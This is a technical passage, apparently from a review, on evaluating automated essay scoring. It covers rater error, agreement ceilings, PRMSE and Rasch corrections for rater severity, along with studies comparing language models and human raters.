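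Random assignment keeps a rater's severity from being confused with the quality of the essays. If one strict rater had scored all the answers to a hard prompt, nobody could tell whether the low scores came from the prompt or the rater. With random pairs, each rater scores a fair sample. If the 26 raters shared the work evenly, each scored about 500 essays, and each of the 325 possible pairs had about 20 essays in common. That overlap is enough to link all the raters, so a researcher who knows who gave each score can estimate each rater's severity and correct for it.

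Although ELLIPSE is well documented, its raters agreed with an average QWK of only 0.50 over the six traits by Uto's figures, close to the trait figures for ASAP's set 8. ELLIPSE's advantage is that users can explain the 0.50 as the agreement between two randomly chosen members of a known pool and work out how far it limits any program's results.

The Learning Agency's *Competition Data* describes PERSUADE as a collection of over 25,000 argumentative essays by American middle and high school students on 15 prompts. Its makers divided each essay into parts such as the lead, position, claims and counterclaims, and recorded how effective each part was. Researchers can use these labels to test whether a program's scores depend on the argument. For example, a program that measures argument should give different scores to two essays of the same length if one has effective claims and the other has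 weak ones, but a program that only counts words would not.

Labelling the parts of an essay still depends on human judgement. Two readers may disagree about whether a sentence is a claim or evidence for the previous claim, and a program trained on the labels also learns how the annotators settled such cases.

ASAP 2.0 corrects some of the first collection's faults. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that it contains 24,728 essays, 17,307 for training and 7,421 for testing. Every essay has one overall score from 1 to 6, whereas the first collection had eight scales and several rules for combining scores. ASAP 2.0 also includes demographic data about the students, which the first ASAP files lack. In one task, students read about a man named Luke and write from his point of view to persuade others to join the Seagoing Cowboys program.

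### Checking for bias by student group

Demographic data let researchers test whether a program scores some groups of students too low. The simplest test is to subtract the human score from the program's score on each essay and compare the average difference across groups.

Checking a scoring program for bias affecting a group of students takes many essays. Suppose the program's scores correlate with the human scores at 0.75 and both have the same spread. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of about 0.71, measured in standard deviations of the scores. In the 7,421 test essays of ASAP 2.0, a group that makes up a tenth of the students has about 740 essays, and its average difference has a margin of error of about 0.05. In a set the size of ASAP's set 8, the same group would have about 72 essays and a margin of error of about 0.16. That is larger than the average difference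 of 0.15 that testing programmes usually allow across all students, so a serious bias could go unnoticed.

A more refined check compares students from different groups who received the same human score, but it can show bias where there is none. Suppose the human scores have a reliability of 0.70, and one group averages 3 while another averages 4. A student in the first group who gets a 4 was probably somewhat lucky, and the best estimate of that student's true score is 0.70 × 4 + 0.30 × 3, or 3.7. For a student in the second group with a 4, the best estimate is 4. Among students with a human score of 4, a program that predicted true scores perfectly would therefore score the first group 0.3 points lower on average, and the check would show this difference as bias.

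Researchers can correct for this if they know how reliable the human scores are. ASAP 2.0 gives each essay a single overall score, so its users depend on the reliability figures its makers report.

Neither check can detect a bias that the human raters share, because a program trained on their scores will probably copy it. Finding such a bias requires having raters with different training rescore essays from the affected group, or comparing the scores with evidence from outside the test.

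## How high agreement can go when the human scores contain error

Even a program that gave every essay its true score could not exactly match human scores that contain error. A developer who reports a QWK of 0.75 therefore needs to know how high it could have gone with those raters. Uto calculates the highest QWK that a program could reach against a given set of human scores. Another method, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), estimates how far a program's scores are from the true scores. Both methods need essays that two people have scored independently.

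### The limit for a perfect scorer

Uto starts from a reference score $Y$ that is the average of two raters' scores. In the true-score model, $Y$ is the true score $T$ plus the average of the two raters' errors. A perfect scorer's output is simply $T$. Since the errors have nothing to do with $T$, the covariance of $T$ and $Y$ is the variance of $T$, and the correlation between them is

$$r_{\max} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_Y} = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_Y} = \sqrt{\rho_2}$$

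where $\rho_2$ is the reliability of the two-rater average. If the program's scores have the same average and spread as $Y$, its QWK is about equal to this correlation. Uto calls $\sqrt{\rho_2}$ the theoretical ceiling.

A testing programme that wants software to replace one of its two raters can set a lower standard. Suppose a program's errors are as large as one rater's and unrelated to the errors in the reference. Its reliability is then $\rho_1$, the same as a single rater's, and its correlation with the reference is

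$$r_{\text{HL}} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y} = \sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_2}$$

Uto's "human-like ceiling" is the QWK to expect from a third rater measured against the average of the other two. The name is a little misleading, because a program that makes smaller errors than a human can exceed it.

Researchers more often compare a program's QWK with the QWK between the two human raters. Under this model, the human QWK is $\rho_1$, or a little less if the raters differ in severity or spread. It is lower than both ceilings because both sets of scores contain one rater's full error. A third rater's scores contain as much error, but they are compared with an average that contains less, and a perfect scorer makes no errors.

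The table shows all three figures for raters of different quality. The first row uses the correlation between Diederich's readers, and the third uses 0.67, the level at which two readings become reliable enough for most purposes.

| Reliability of one rater | QWK between two raters | Human-like ceiling | Theoretical ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
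| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The worse the raters, the more their agreement understates what a program could achieve.

Uto checked the formulas on simulated essays, whose true scores are known. Each simulation had 1,000 essays with scores from 0 to 10 and two raters who made random errors. With the largest errors, the QWK between the two raters was only 0.48, but a perfect scorer's QWK against their average was 0.797. The formula, which uses only the raters' scores, gave 0.806. Its result was too high by about 0.01 or less at every level of error, probably because scores are whole numbers and rounding adds a little error.

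### The ceilings for ASAP and ELLIPSE

Uto then calculated the ceilings for the 2012 competition essays (ASAP) and for ELLIPSE, both of which have two trained raters per essay. The figures are averages over ASAP's eight sets and ELLIPSE's six traits. Uto also trained and tested BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for essay scoring. The last row gives published results for two stronger systems, NPCR on ASAP and MTAA on ELLIPSE.

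| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| QWK between two human raters | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Human-like ceiling | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Theoretical ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| BERT | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Best published system | 0.817 | 0.685 |

The set-ups behind the published results differ slightly from Uto's. Uto's ceilings assume that the reference score is an average, but NPCR appears to predict ASAP's original reference scores, which are not averages in sets 2 to 6. MTAA's developers merged the ELLIPSE training and test essays and split them again, so they did not test on the essays Uto used to calculate the ceilings. Given these differences, NPCR's lead of 0.012 over the human-like ceiling is too small to mean much, but MTAA's lead of 0.108 is harder to dismiss.

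BERT is the only system that Uto tested in exactly the same set-up as the ceilings, and on average it falls short of a single rater on both collections. On ELLIPSE, BERT's average correlation with the reference is 0.571, almost the same as the human-like ceiling of 0.577, so it ranks the essays about as well as one rater would. Its QWK is lower mostly because its scores have a different average or spread, and a developer can often fix that by rescaling them.

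The ASAP average also combines sets with very different results. NPCR exceeds the human-like ceiling on sets 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8 and falls below it on sets 2, 3 and 4. On set 2, NPCR reaches a QWK of only 0.750, against a human-like ceiling of 0.855, although it is a decade newer than the commercial programs in the competition. The reference for that set is one rater's score, which is harder to match than an average, but a second human rater should still reach about 0.81 against it.

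Uto gives no margins of error for the ceilings, but they can be estimated for Set 8, which has the fewest essays (723) and the least agreement between raters. The correlation of 0.63 between its raters has a margin of error of about ±0.04, which puts the human-like ceiling between 0.66 and 0.74 and the theoretical ceiling between 0.86 and 0.90. NPCR's 0.779 is above the first range and below the second, so the conclusion for this set still holds.

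### What "exceeds human agreement" means

A program exceeds human agreement if its QWK with the reference is higher than the QWK between two raters. On average, NPCR does so by 0.063 on ASAP and MTAA by 0.184 on ELLIPSE. A third rater would also have exceeded human agreement, by 0.051 on ASAP and 0.076 on ELLIPSE, because an average is easier to agree with than one person's score. About four fifths of NPCR's lead and two fifths of MTAA's therefore come from the choice of reference.

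A program is less accurate than a single human rater if it agrees with the two-rater average only as well as the two raters agree with each other. On ASAP, a program whose QWK with that average is 0.754 has a correlation of about 0.81 with the true scores (0.754 divided by 0.926, the correlation between the average and the true scores). Its scores account for 66% of the variation in true scores, compared with about 75% for one rater's scores. With raters like those of ELLIPSE, the program's scores would account for about 38% and one rater's for about 50%.

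A program's lead over human agreement also depends heavily on the raters. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, simulated one program and compared it with pairs of raters of different quality. The program beat human agreement by about 0.05 when the raters correlated at 0.80. With raters who correlated at 0.40, the lead grew to about 0.30, though the program's scores were the same. A vendor could therefore make a product look better on this measure by choosing worse raters.

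This also weakens the rule in Williamson and colleagues' framework that a machine's agreement with humans may be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans. Loukina and colleagues simulated 25 scoring programs of known quality and gave each one a different pair of raters, as happens when separate studies use separate essays. When they ranked the programs by the difference between human-human and human-machine agreement, some nearly perfect programs ranked below mediocre ones.

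A fairer test compares the program and individual raters with the same independent reference. Wilkens and colleagues came close to this with the French essays that 9 to 55 people had rated, so their claim that automated systems "outperform human raters across all metrics" is stronger for that collection than if it rested on agreement between two raters.

### Measuring error against the true score

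PRMSE removes the raters' error from the comparison instead of setting a limit that allows for it. It grew out of work by the statistician Shelby Haberman in the 2000s, and ETS researchers have since promoted it for essay scoring. QWK treats the two sets of scores alike and measures how closely they match, whereas PRMSE measures how well the program predicts the true score. Haberman (2019) emphasises in *Measures of Agreement Versus Measures of Prediction Accuracy* that the two kinds of measure have different appropriate uses.

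Nobody can observe an essay's true score, but the average error can still be worked out. If $M$ is the machine's score and $H$ a rater's, the average squared difference between them contains both the machine's error and the rater's. The two errors are unrelated, so they add up, and Casabianca and colleagues recover the machine's part by subtraction:

$$\text{MSE}(M, T) = \text{MSE}(M, H) - \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

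Here MSE is the mean squared error and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of a rater's error. PRMSE then compares the machine's error with the error of a lazy alternative, which is to give every essay the average score:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(M, T)}{\sigma_T^2}$$

A PRMSE of 1 means that the machine predicts true scores perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than the average score.

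The rater error comes from the double-scored essays. Two raters' scores for one essay differ only because of their errors, so the average squared difference is twice the variance of one rater's error. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for ETS's free evaluation software, gives the formula

$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2 = \frac{1}{2N_2}\sum_{i=1}^{N_2}(H_{i} - H2_{i})^2$$

where $N_2$ is the number of double-scored essays, and $H$ and $H2$ are the two raters' scores. The six essays that raters A and B scored at the start had two disagreements of one point, so the estimate would be 2/12, or 0.17. If the machine is compared with the average of two raters instead of one, only half of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is subtracted, because averaging has already removed the other half.

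The table gives an example in which one machine is evaluated against two groups of raters. $R^2$ is calculated like PRMSE but without the correction for rater error, so it measures how well the machine predicts the scores a rater actually gave.

| | Better raters | Worse raters |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true scores | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Variance of a rater's error | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Variance of a rater's scores | 1.00 | 1.25 |
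| Machine's squared error against one rater | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| $R^2$ | 1 − 0.40/1.00 = 0.60 | 1 − 0.65/1.25 = 0.48 |
| Machine's squared error against true scores | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15 |
| PRMSE | 1 − 0.15/0.75 = 0.80 | 1 − 0.15/0.75 = 0.80 |

The machine's scores are identical in both columns. $R^2$ falls by 0.12 because the raters got worse, while PRMSE stays the same.

Loukina and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated scores for 10,000 essays. As the correlation between raters rose from 0.40 to 0.80, one program's $R^2$ rose from 0.43 to 0.71, but its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80. Ranking the 25 programs by PRMSE gave the correct order, even though each program was evaluated against different raters. The correction does not change the ranking of programs tested on the same essays with the same human scores, so it matters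 mainly for comparisons between studies.

A large panel of raters would achieve the same thing without a formula, because the average of many ratings approaches the true score. Loukina and colleagues estimated that each of their simulated essays would have needed at least ten more ratings, which few programmes could afford.

### Comparing PRMSE with a human rater's

*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* reports PRMSE alongside QWK and treats an AI grader as adequate if its PRMSE is high and comparable to a second human rater's. In the example above, the better raters have an error variance of 0.25, so the human PRMSE is 1 − 0.25/0.75, or 0.67. The machine's 0.80 looks much better by comparison.

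Part of that lead arises because a program that minimises squared error pulls its scores towards the average when its predictions are uncertain, which reduces its error. Raters do not do this. Pulling each rater's scores towards the average by the best amount would raise the human PRMSE from 0.67 to 0.75, which is the rater's reliability. The machine would still be ahead, but by much less.

The same adjustment connects PRMSE to Uto's ceilings. Dividing a program's correlation with the reference by the theoretical ceiling gives its correlation with the true scores, and squaring that gives the highest PRMSE the program could reach by rescaling its scores. This is about 0.78 for NPCR on ASAP, using its QWK because no correlation is available, and about 0.77 for MTAA on ELLIPSE, whose correlation is 0.717. The two systems' QWKs are 0.13 apart, yet they seem to predict true scores about equally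 well. A single rater reaches 0.75 on ASAP and only 0.50 on ELLIPSE, so most of the difference between the two QWKs comes from the raters.

Rescaling can also move QWK and PRMSE in opposite directions. Suppose a program's scores correlate with the true scores at 0.70 and one rater's reliability is 0.75. With the spread that gives the smallest error, the program has a PRMSE of 0.49 and a QWK of 0.54 against one rater. If its developer stretches the scores to match the raters' spread, as e-rater's developers did, the order of the essays stays the same, but QWK rises to 0.61 and PRMSE falls to 0.28. QWK rises because the stretched scores are distributed more like a human's, and PRMSE falls because stretching increases the error in predicting the true scores. A testing programme that will report the machine's score on its own should check both figures before choosing a scale.

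### How high PRMSE needs to be

PRMSE had no accepted minimum in 2023, when Casabianca and colleagues tried to find one. They used the picture-description task from the English test for schoolchildren, which the machine scored extremely well, with a PRMSE of 0.986. They degraded the machine's scores on this task and recalculated the final results of 11,532 test takers.

Adding random noise to the machine scores lowered PRMSE to 0.464. On the full test, where the task supplied less than 5% of the points, the share of test takers placed in the same one of four performance levels as with a human score fell from 99.3% to 96.8%. In a shortened test where the task supplied 8.7% of the points, the share fell from 98.8% to 90.0%. Other kinds of error had different effects. In the shortened test, the share was 92.2% when machine scores were too high on average (PRMSE 0.661) and 98.7% when they were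 too spread out (PRMSE 0.678).

Casabianca and colleagues suggest a minimum of 0.70, below which a programme would need other evidence that the machine's scores are sound. Between 0.70 and about 0.95, they would also consider the stakes and the task's share of the total score. The study used only one task, which counted for little, so 0.70 may be too lenient for a test of one or two essays.

A PRMSE of 0.70 corresponds to a correlation of 0.84 with the true scores and is not equivalent to a QWK of 0.70. Whether a program with that PRMSE meets the usual QWK threshold depends on how reliable the raters are.

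### What the corrections assume

The most important assumption is that raters' errors are independent, because both methods estimate rater error from how much raters disagree. If the second rater can see the first rater's score, the two will disagree less and both methods will underestimate their error. Suppose the better raters in the example appeared to have an error variance of 0.10 instead of 0.25. The machine's PRMSE would be 0.67 instead of 0.80, because the calculation would count some of the raters' error as the machine's.

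Errors that all the raters share do not show up as disagreement, so both methods count them as part of the true score. Uto acknowledges that in that case the real ceiling may be lower than the calculated one.

PRMSE also assumes that rater error averages zero and does not depend on the essay. The second assumption is at best approximately true, since Raczynski's raters were much less accurate on essays that divided the experts. Loukina and colleagues leave the effect of such essays to future research.

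Because of these assumptions, they advise programmes to spread the scoring over many raters and check that the two sets of human scores have similar averages and spreads. The double-scored essays must also be a random sample, because a programme that sends only difficult essays to a second rater will overestimate the error on ordinary ones. With an error estimate of 0.35 instead of 0.25, the machine in the example would appear to have a PRMSE of 0.92.

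Small samples can cause the same problem by chance. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 double-scored essays, or about 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65. The number of double-scored essays matters, rather than their share of the total. In their simulations with raters who correlated at 0.40, estimates for one program differed by as much as 1.01 with 100 double-scored essays, and some were around 1.6. With 1,000 essays, they differed by up to 0.24. When raters correlated at 0.80, the estimates differed by up to 0.12 with 100 essays and 0.06 with 1,000.

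A machine's true PRMSE cannot exceed 1, so an estimate above 1 is a sign of estimation error. This happens when the estimate of rater error is larger than the machine's measured disagreement with the raters. For example, if the better raters' error variance were by chance estimated at 0.45, the machine's squared error would be 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05, and its PRMSE would be 1.09. A smaller overestimate of rater error gives no such warning, because the PRMSE stays below 1 and looks like a good result.

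### A check with 80 raters

When only two raters score each essay, we can't measure how well a third would have agreed with their average. A collection with many raters allows a direct test. Uehara (2026) ran this test on speech instead of essays in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*. The 140 speakers, nearly all of them Asian college students, were recorded trying to persuade a supervisor to let them keep a part-time job. About 80 raters scored every recording from 0 to 10 on ten criteria, including fluency.

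The reliability of the 80-rater average for fluency was 0.979, which implies a reliability of 0.371 for one rater. Uto's formula then gives an expected correlation of √(0.371 × 0.979), or 0.60, between one rater and the average. The mean correlation Uehara measured was 0.62. This supports the formula well, but these were rank correlations, so the check does not cover the step from correlation to QWK.

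The median rater correlated with the consensus at 0.73, well above the mean of 0.62, so a minority of raters must have agreed with the consensus very poorly. The formula treats all raters as equally accurate and describes the average one, so it sets a lower standard than the typical rater meets. A programme that dismissed its weakest raters would raise the standard that a machine has to reach.

Uehara's program combined five measurements, such as the share of time spent in silence, with a language model's judgement of the transcript. The program did not learn from the human scores. Its correlation with the consensus on 130 recordings was 0.818, higher than that of 81% of the raters, though the best rater reached 0.88. Uehara concludes that the program does at least as well as a single trained human.

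How high agreement can go depends on how much training the human raters had. Ishikawa (2024) explains in *The ICNALE Global Rating Archives* that the raters read a guide and had to pass an online check test before they started. About half were English teachers, others worked in business or taught other subjects, and 12 of the 80 had never rated a student's speech. Ishikawa wanted the "collective intelligence" of varied listeners instead of a few experts' judgement. The raters also had to keep their average score between 4 and 6 and their standard deviation between 2 and 3, which limits severity and central tendency but does not teach raters what kind of speech should receive a particular score.

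Pairs of these raters correlated at 0.39 on average, not far above the 0.31 of Diederich's untrained readers in 1961. If they had correlated at 0.67, we would expect one rater to correlate with the 80-rater average at about 0.82, the same as the program. The program is clearly better than the average rater in this archive and probably about as good as a well-trained one.

Researchers could run the same check on writing, because the archive also contains 140 essays with 80 raters each. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) uses these essays to study language models as scorers and reports 123,195 ratings. The essay raters had the same brief training as the speech raters, and 10 of the 80 had never rated an essay.

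## Rater errors copied into machine scores, and attempts to remove them

The ceilings and the PRMSE allow for raters' errors in evaluations of a finished program. But developers also use human scores to build the program, and software trained to predict those scores learns the raters' habits along with the rubric.

### How a habit gets into the software

Suppose one rater scores all the training essays and is half a point too severe. Software fitted to those scores will also score new essays about half a point too low, and its agreement with that rater will look excellent.

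With more raters, severe and lenient ones tend to cancel out. If raters' severities have a standard deviation of half a point and each rater scores a random share of the essays, the software's average score will typically be off by 0.35 points with two raters but only 0.08 with 40. If a severe rater instead scores most of the essays from one school, the software can learn to mark down the topics and vocabulary common there, and it will then mark down similar students elsewhere.

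Adding raters does not correct central tendency if most of them share it. Suppose the scores that essays deserve have a standard deviation of one point, and raters pull every score 30% of the way towards the middle. They will score an essay that deserves to be two points above average only 1.4 points above. Software that minimises squared error narrows the scores further. If its scores correlate with the deserved scores at 0.8, it will score this essay only about 0.9 points above average. Stretching the software's scores to match the raters' spread removes much of the narrowing added by the software but none of the narrowing introduced by the raters.

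In *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018) used data from a large-scale writing assessment to study how rater errors are copied into machine scores. They concluded that the software may replicate effects such as severity and central tendency if these are present in the training scores. Three of the five researchers worked for Pearson or ETS, which had no obvious interest in this result. The researchers also point out that developers rarely examine the quality of the ratings they train on.

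The damage from rater errors depends on how many raters there are and how they divide the essays. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, cite research that found few large rater effects in the big, highly trained pools that testing companies use. The risk is greater for a small developer with a handful of raters. Wind (2018), in *Examining the Impacts of Rater Effects in Performance Assessments*, found that severity, central tendency and erratic scoring substantially changed estimates of students' achievement and the categories students were placed in.

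One remedy is to discard suspicious scores before training. *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings* (2018) introduces a collection of essays whose raters explained their scores in comments. The researchers used the comments to estimate how biased each score was, and proposed removing essays with suspect scores from the training data. This loses essays, though, and probably not at random. If unusual essays attract the most biased comments, the software will be trained on fewer of them. The other remedy is to keep every essay and correct its score.

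### The many-facet Rasch model

The standard tool for correcting scores is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. It belongs to item response theory, a family of statistical models that explain test results by the ability of the people and the difficulty of the questions. The "facets" are the things that affect a score, and the rater is one of them:

$$\ln\frac{P_{jirk}}{P_{jir(k-1)}} = \theta_j - \delta_i - \beta_r - \tau_k$$

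The left side of the equation is the log-odds that writer $j$ gets a score of $k$ instead of $k-1$ on task $i$ from rater $r$. It equals the writer's ability $\theta_j$, minus the task's difficulty $\delta_i$, minus the rater's severity $\beta_r$, minus the difficulty $\tau_k$ of the step up to score $k$. At 0 logits, the unit of log-odds, the two scores are equally likely, and at 1 logit the higher score is 2.7 times as likely as the lower.

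For example, two raters score a task of average difficulty on a four-point scale with steps at −2, 0 and 2. Rater A is lenient, with a severity of −1, and rater B is severe, with a severity of 1. The formula gives the probability of each score, from which we can calculate the average score each rater would give.

| Writer's ability | Average score from A | Average score from B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
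| 0 | 2.98 | 2.02 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 3.71 | 2.98 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 0.24 |

Raters A and B score an average writer about one point apart. If one student gets a 3 from A and another gets a 2 from B, the first student's raw score is one point higher. But the model estimates an ability of about 0 for both students, and a rater of average severity would give each about 2.5.

A programme shouldn't simply add a point to all of B's scores, because the gap in the table shrinks for strong writers, who usually get a 4 from both raters.

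In practice nobody knows the severities in advance. A computer estimates them together with the abilities, by finding the values that best explain all the scores at once. This works only if common essays link the raters. Suppose A scores only essays from one school, with an average of 3, and B scores only essays from another, with an average of 2. B may be harsher, or the second school's students may write worse. The formula can't settle it, because adding the same number $c$ to B's severity and to the ability of every student B scored changes nothing:

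$$(\theta_j + c) - (\beta_B + c) = \theta_j - \beta_B$$

If both raters score some of the same essays, the difference between the raters can be measured without students' abilities affecting it. With errors as large as those in the example, ten common essays would be enough to estimate the gap between A and B to within about 0.3 points, and 100 to within about 0.1. A and C can be compared without any common essays if both share some with B.

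This overlap can be hard to arrange when different departments or test centres use their own raters. Uto and Aramaki (2024), in *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, propose using software instead. They train it to predict students' abilities in one group, apply it to the other group's essays, and use the predictions to put both groups on one scale. In their experiments, this was about as accurate as having a few students in common. The method assumes that the software works equally well on both groups, which nobody can check when nothing else connects them.

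The basic formula accounts only for severity. Researchers capture central tendency by giving each rater a separate set of steps. A rater with steps at −4, 0 and 4 gives nearly everyone a 2 or 3, since the first step is very easy and the last very hard. Uto and Aramaki describe a version that adds a number for each rater's consistency.

### Training software on adjusted scores

If the Rasch model can remove a rater's severity from a score, a developer can train software on the adjusted score. In *Learning Automated Essay Scoring Models Using Item-Response-Theory-Based Scores*, Uto and Okano (2021) first estimate an adjusted score for each essay, using a model that includes each rater's severity, consistency and rating-scale steps. They then train a neural network to predict the adjusted scores instead of the raw ones.

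The public ASAP files could not supply the training data because they don't identify the raters. Uto and Okano recruited 38 native English speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rescore the 1,805 essays of set 5, with four raters per essay. The average and spread of scores differed greatly from one rater to the next, as one would expect from people without a testing programme's training.

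The experiment measured how much the software's predictions change when different raters supply its training scores. The researchers made ten versions of the training data, each time picking one of the four scores for each essay at random. They trained the software on each version and compared the ten sets of predictions. With every kind of neural network they tried, the predictions agreed more closely when the training scores were adjusted.

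This is good evidence that adjustment makes software depend less on which rater scored which essay, but weaker evidence that the scores are more accurate, since software can be consistently wrong. The test also favoured adjustment, because the researchers estimated each rater's habits from all four scores per essay before drawing the single scores. A testing programme with only one score per essay would have no overlap between raters from which to estimate those habits.

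### Correcting the ratings used to evaluate AI

AI developers often hire people to rate their systems' output, so they face the same problem. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed ratings released by OpenAI, in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles on seven-point scales. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several language models, human writers, and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences.

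On the 371 summaries with at least two raters, agreement between raters (QWK) ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. The raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but most of them gave a 7 to nearly everything, so chance alone would produce much of that agreement. In the Rasch model, three raters were mostly lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, rater 10, also avoided the ends of the scale.

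The raw averages put a model trained on human-written summaries second and a model trained with human feedback third. Adjusting the scores reversed these two, and including rater effects in the adjustment changed the order further. The first reversal came from a version of the analysis without rater effects, so rater severity can't have caused it. The researchers also fitted the Rasch model separately for each source, after finding that a joint version could not be estimated. Each fit has its own scale, so comparing the sources means assuming that the 19 scales match. The analysis is more convincing about which raters need attention than about which summaries were best.

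### Language models that score without fitting

A large language model that scores essays from a written prompt has its own severity rather than a copy of human raters' severity, because it has not been fitted to any particular group of raters. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured the models' severity in a preregistered study. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 essays from ASAP sets 1, 2, 7 and 8.

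On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. These differences don't show up in the correlations with the human scores, which were between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 models, because correlation doesn't measure severity. On ASAP, the average scores of the two trained human raters differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15% to 33%. The gap between the extremes of 11 models is expected to be larger than the gap between two people, but the standard deviation of the models' severities was still 8 to 15 times what the two humans' scores imply.

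Severity matters most where there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays despite their passing human scores. Correcting for its average offset, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, cut this to 10%, but for another 16% of all the essays, the corrected model gave a pass where the human score was a fail. It still put about a quarter of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark because a single correction cannot fix disagreements that vary from essay to essay.

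Severity can also change sharply between versions of a model. A positive number in the table means the newer version gave higher scores.

| Change of version | Shift in average score, out of 1000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 mid-year, its students' scores would drop by 133 points even if their writing had not changed. A newer version can be harsher or more lenient than an older one, even within one family of models, so the older version's severity doesn't predict the newer one's. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest takes about 100 essays.

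Even a single model version's severity can change with the wording of the prompt. Rewording the English rubric in the prompt considerably changed the order of the models from lenient to severe, although rewording a Portuguese rubric left it mostly intact. A model also seems able to match a human's severity. *Judging the Judges*, a Rasch analysis presented at a conference in April 2026, found that a language model's overall severity mirrored that of a human expert on an English language arts test.

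The models were much more consistent when scoring the same essays repeatedly. Nine of the 12 reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single scoring, and the other three needed two. But measured against trained raters' scores, the best model made smaller errors than a second human on only one of the four ASAP sets.

The study's comparison of halo in models and human raters depended on which essays were scored and how the scores were analysed. The planned test compared the models' halo on the Brazilian essays with that of human raters on ASAP sets 7 and 8, and the models seemed to have more. When the models scored the same ASAP sets, none had more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. The human raters' halo figures were between 0.00 and 0.26 when analysed by themselves and between 0.36 and 0.59 when analysed together with the models, although the human raters' scores had not changed.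 It is still unclear whether the models or the human raters have more halo. Asking a model to score each quality in a separate request roughly halved its halo.

### Ten models trained by one rater

Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) analyzed human and language-model raters together in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*. Thirty American college students each wrote four short pieces in Chinese, using tasks from the Advanced Placement exam that high school students take for college credit. Two certified raters of that exam and ten language models scored all 120 pieces from 0 to 6.

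One of the two humans, R1, also prepared all ten models, giving them the rubric, sample responses and advice on how to apply the rubric. For a story based on four pictures, R1 told the models that a student who covered only three pictures should get a 3 regardless of the quality of the language. The rubric allows a response that scores 3 to leave out parts of the task, but it has no rule that omitting a picture means a 3. If other raters of the exam don't follow R1's rule, all ten models may have learned the same departure from the standard.

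It is unclear from the scores whether this happened. The raters' severity seems to explain the models' agreement with them better than training does, though 30 students are too few to be sure. On the overall scores, the models had a higher QWK with R1 than with the second rater, R2, in 32 of 40 comparisons. This looks like the trainer's influence, but R1 was also harsher than R2, and most of the models were harsher still, so their scores were closer to R1's anyway. On the separate scores for completing the task, R2 was harsher on three of the four tasks, and on each of those most models agreed better with R2.

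The Rasch estimates for the overall scores are below. Jiao and colleagues' software sets the average severity of all 12 raters to zero. The last column is each estimate plus 0.505, which makes zero the average severity of the two human raters.

| Rater | Severity, zero at the average of all 12 | Severity, zero at the average of the two humans |
|---|---|---|
| R2 (human) | −0.81 | −0.31 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | −0.37 | 0.14 |
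| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.30 | 0.21 |
| R1 (human) | −0.20 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.18 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.14 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.10 | 0.41 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.76 |

Jiao and colleagues call ChatGPT 4 the most neutral rater and treat a severity beyond 0.3 in either direction as worth attention. Three models in the middle column exceed that threshold. Measured against the human raters, all ten models are severe, eight of them by more than 0.3. Both columns use the same scores and differ only in where they set zero severity. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on which raters are in the comparison.

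They also suggest that the two humans may have had a slight central tendency, because their scores fitted the Rasch model unusually closely. This is weak evidence, because Yue (2011) found in simulations that fit statistics of this kind were poor at distinguishing centralising raters from normal ones, while the spread of a rater's scores did better. The humans' scores were less spread out than those of the average model on three of the four tasks, but that could also mean that the humans made fewer random errors.

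### An error common to all the raters

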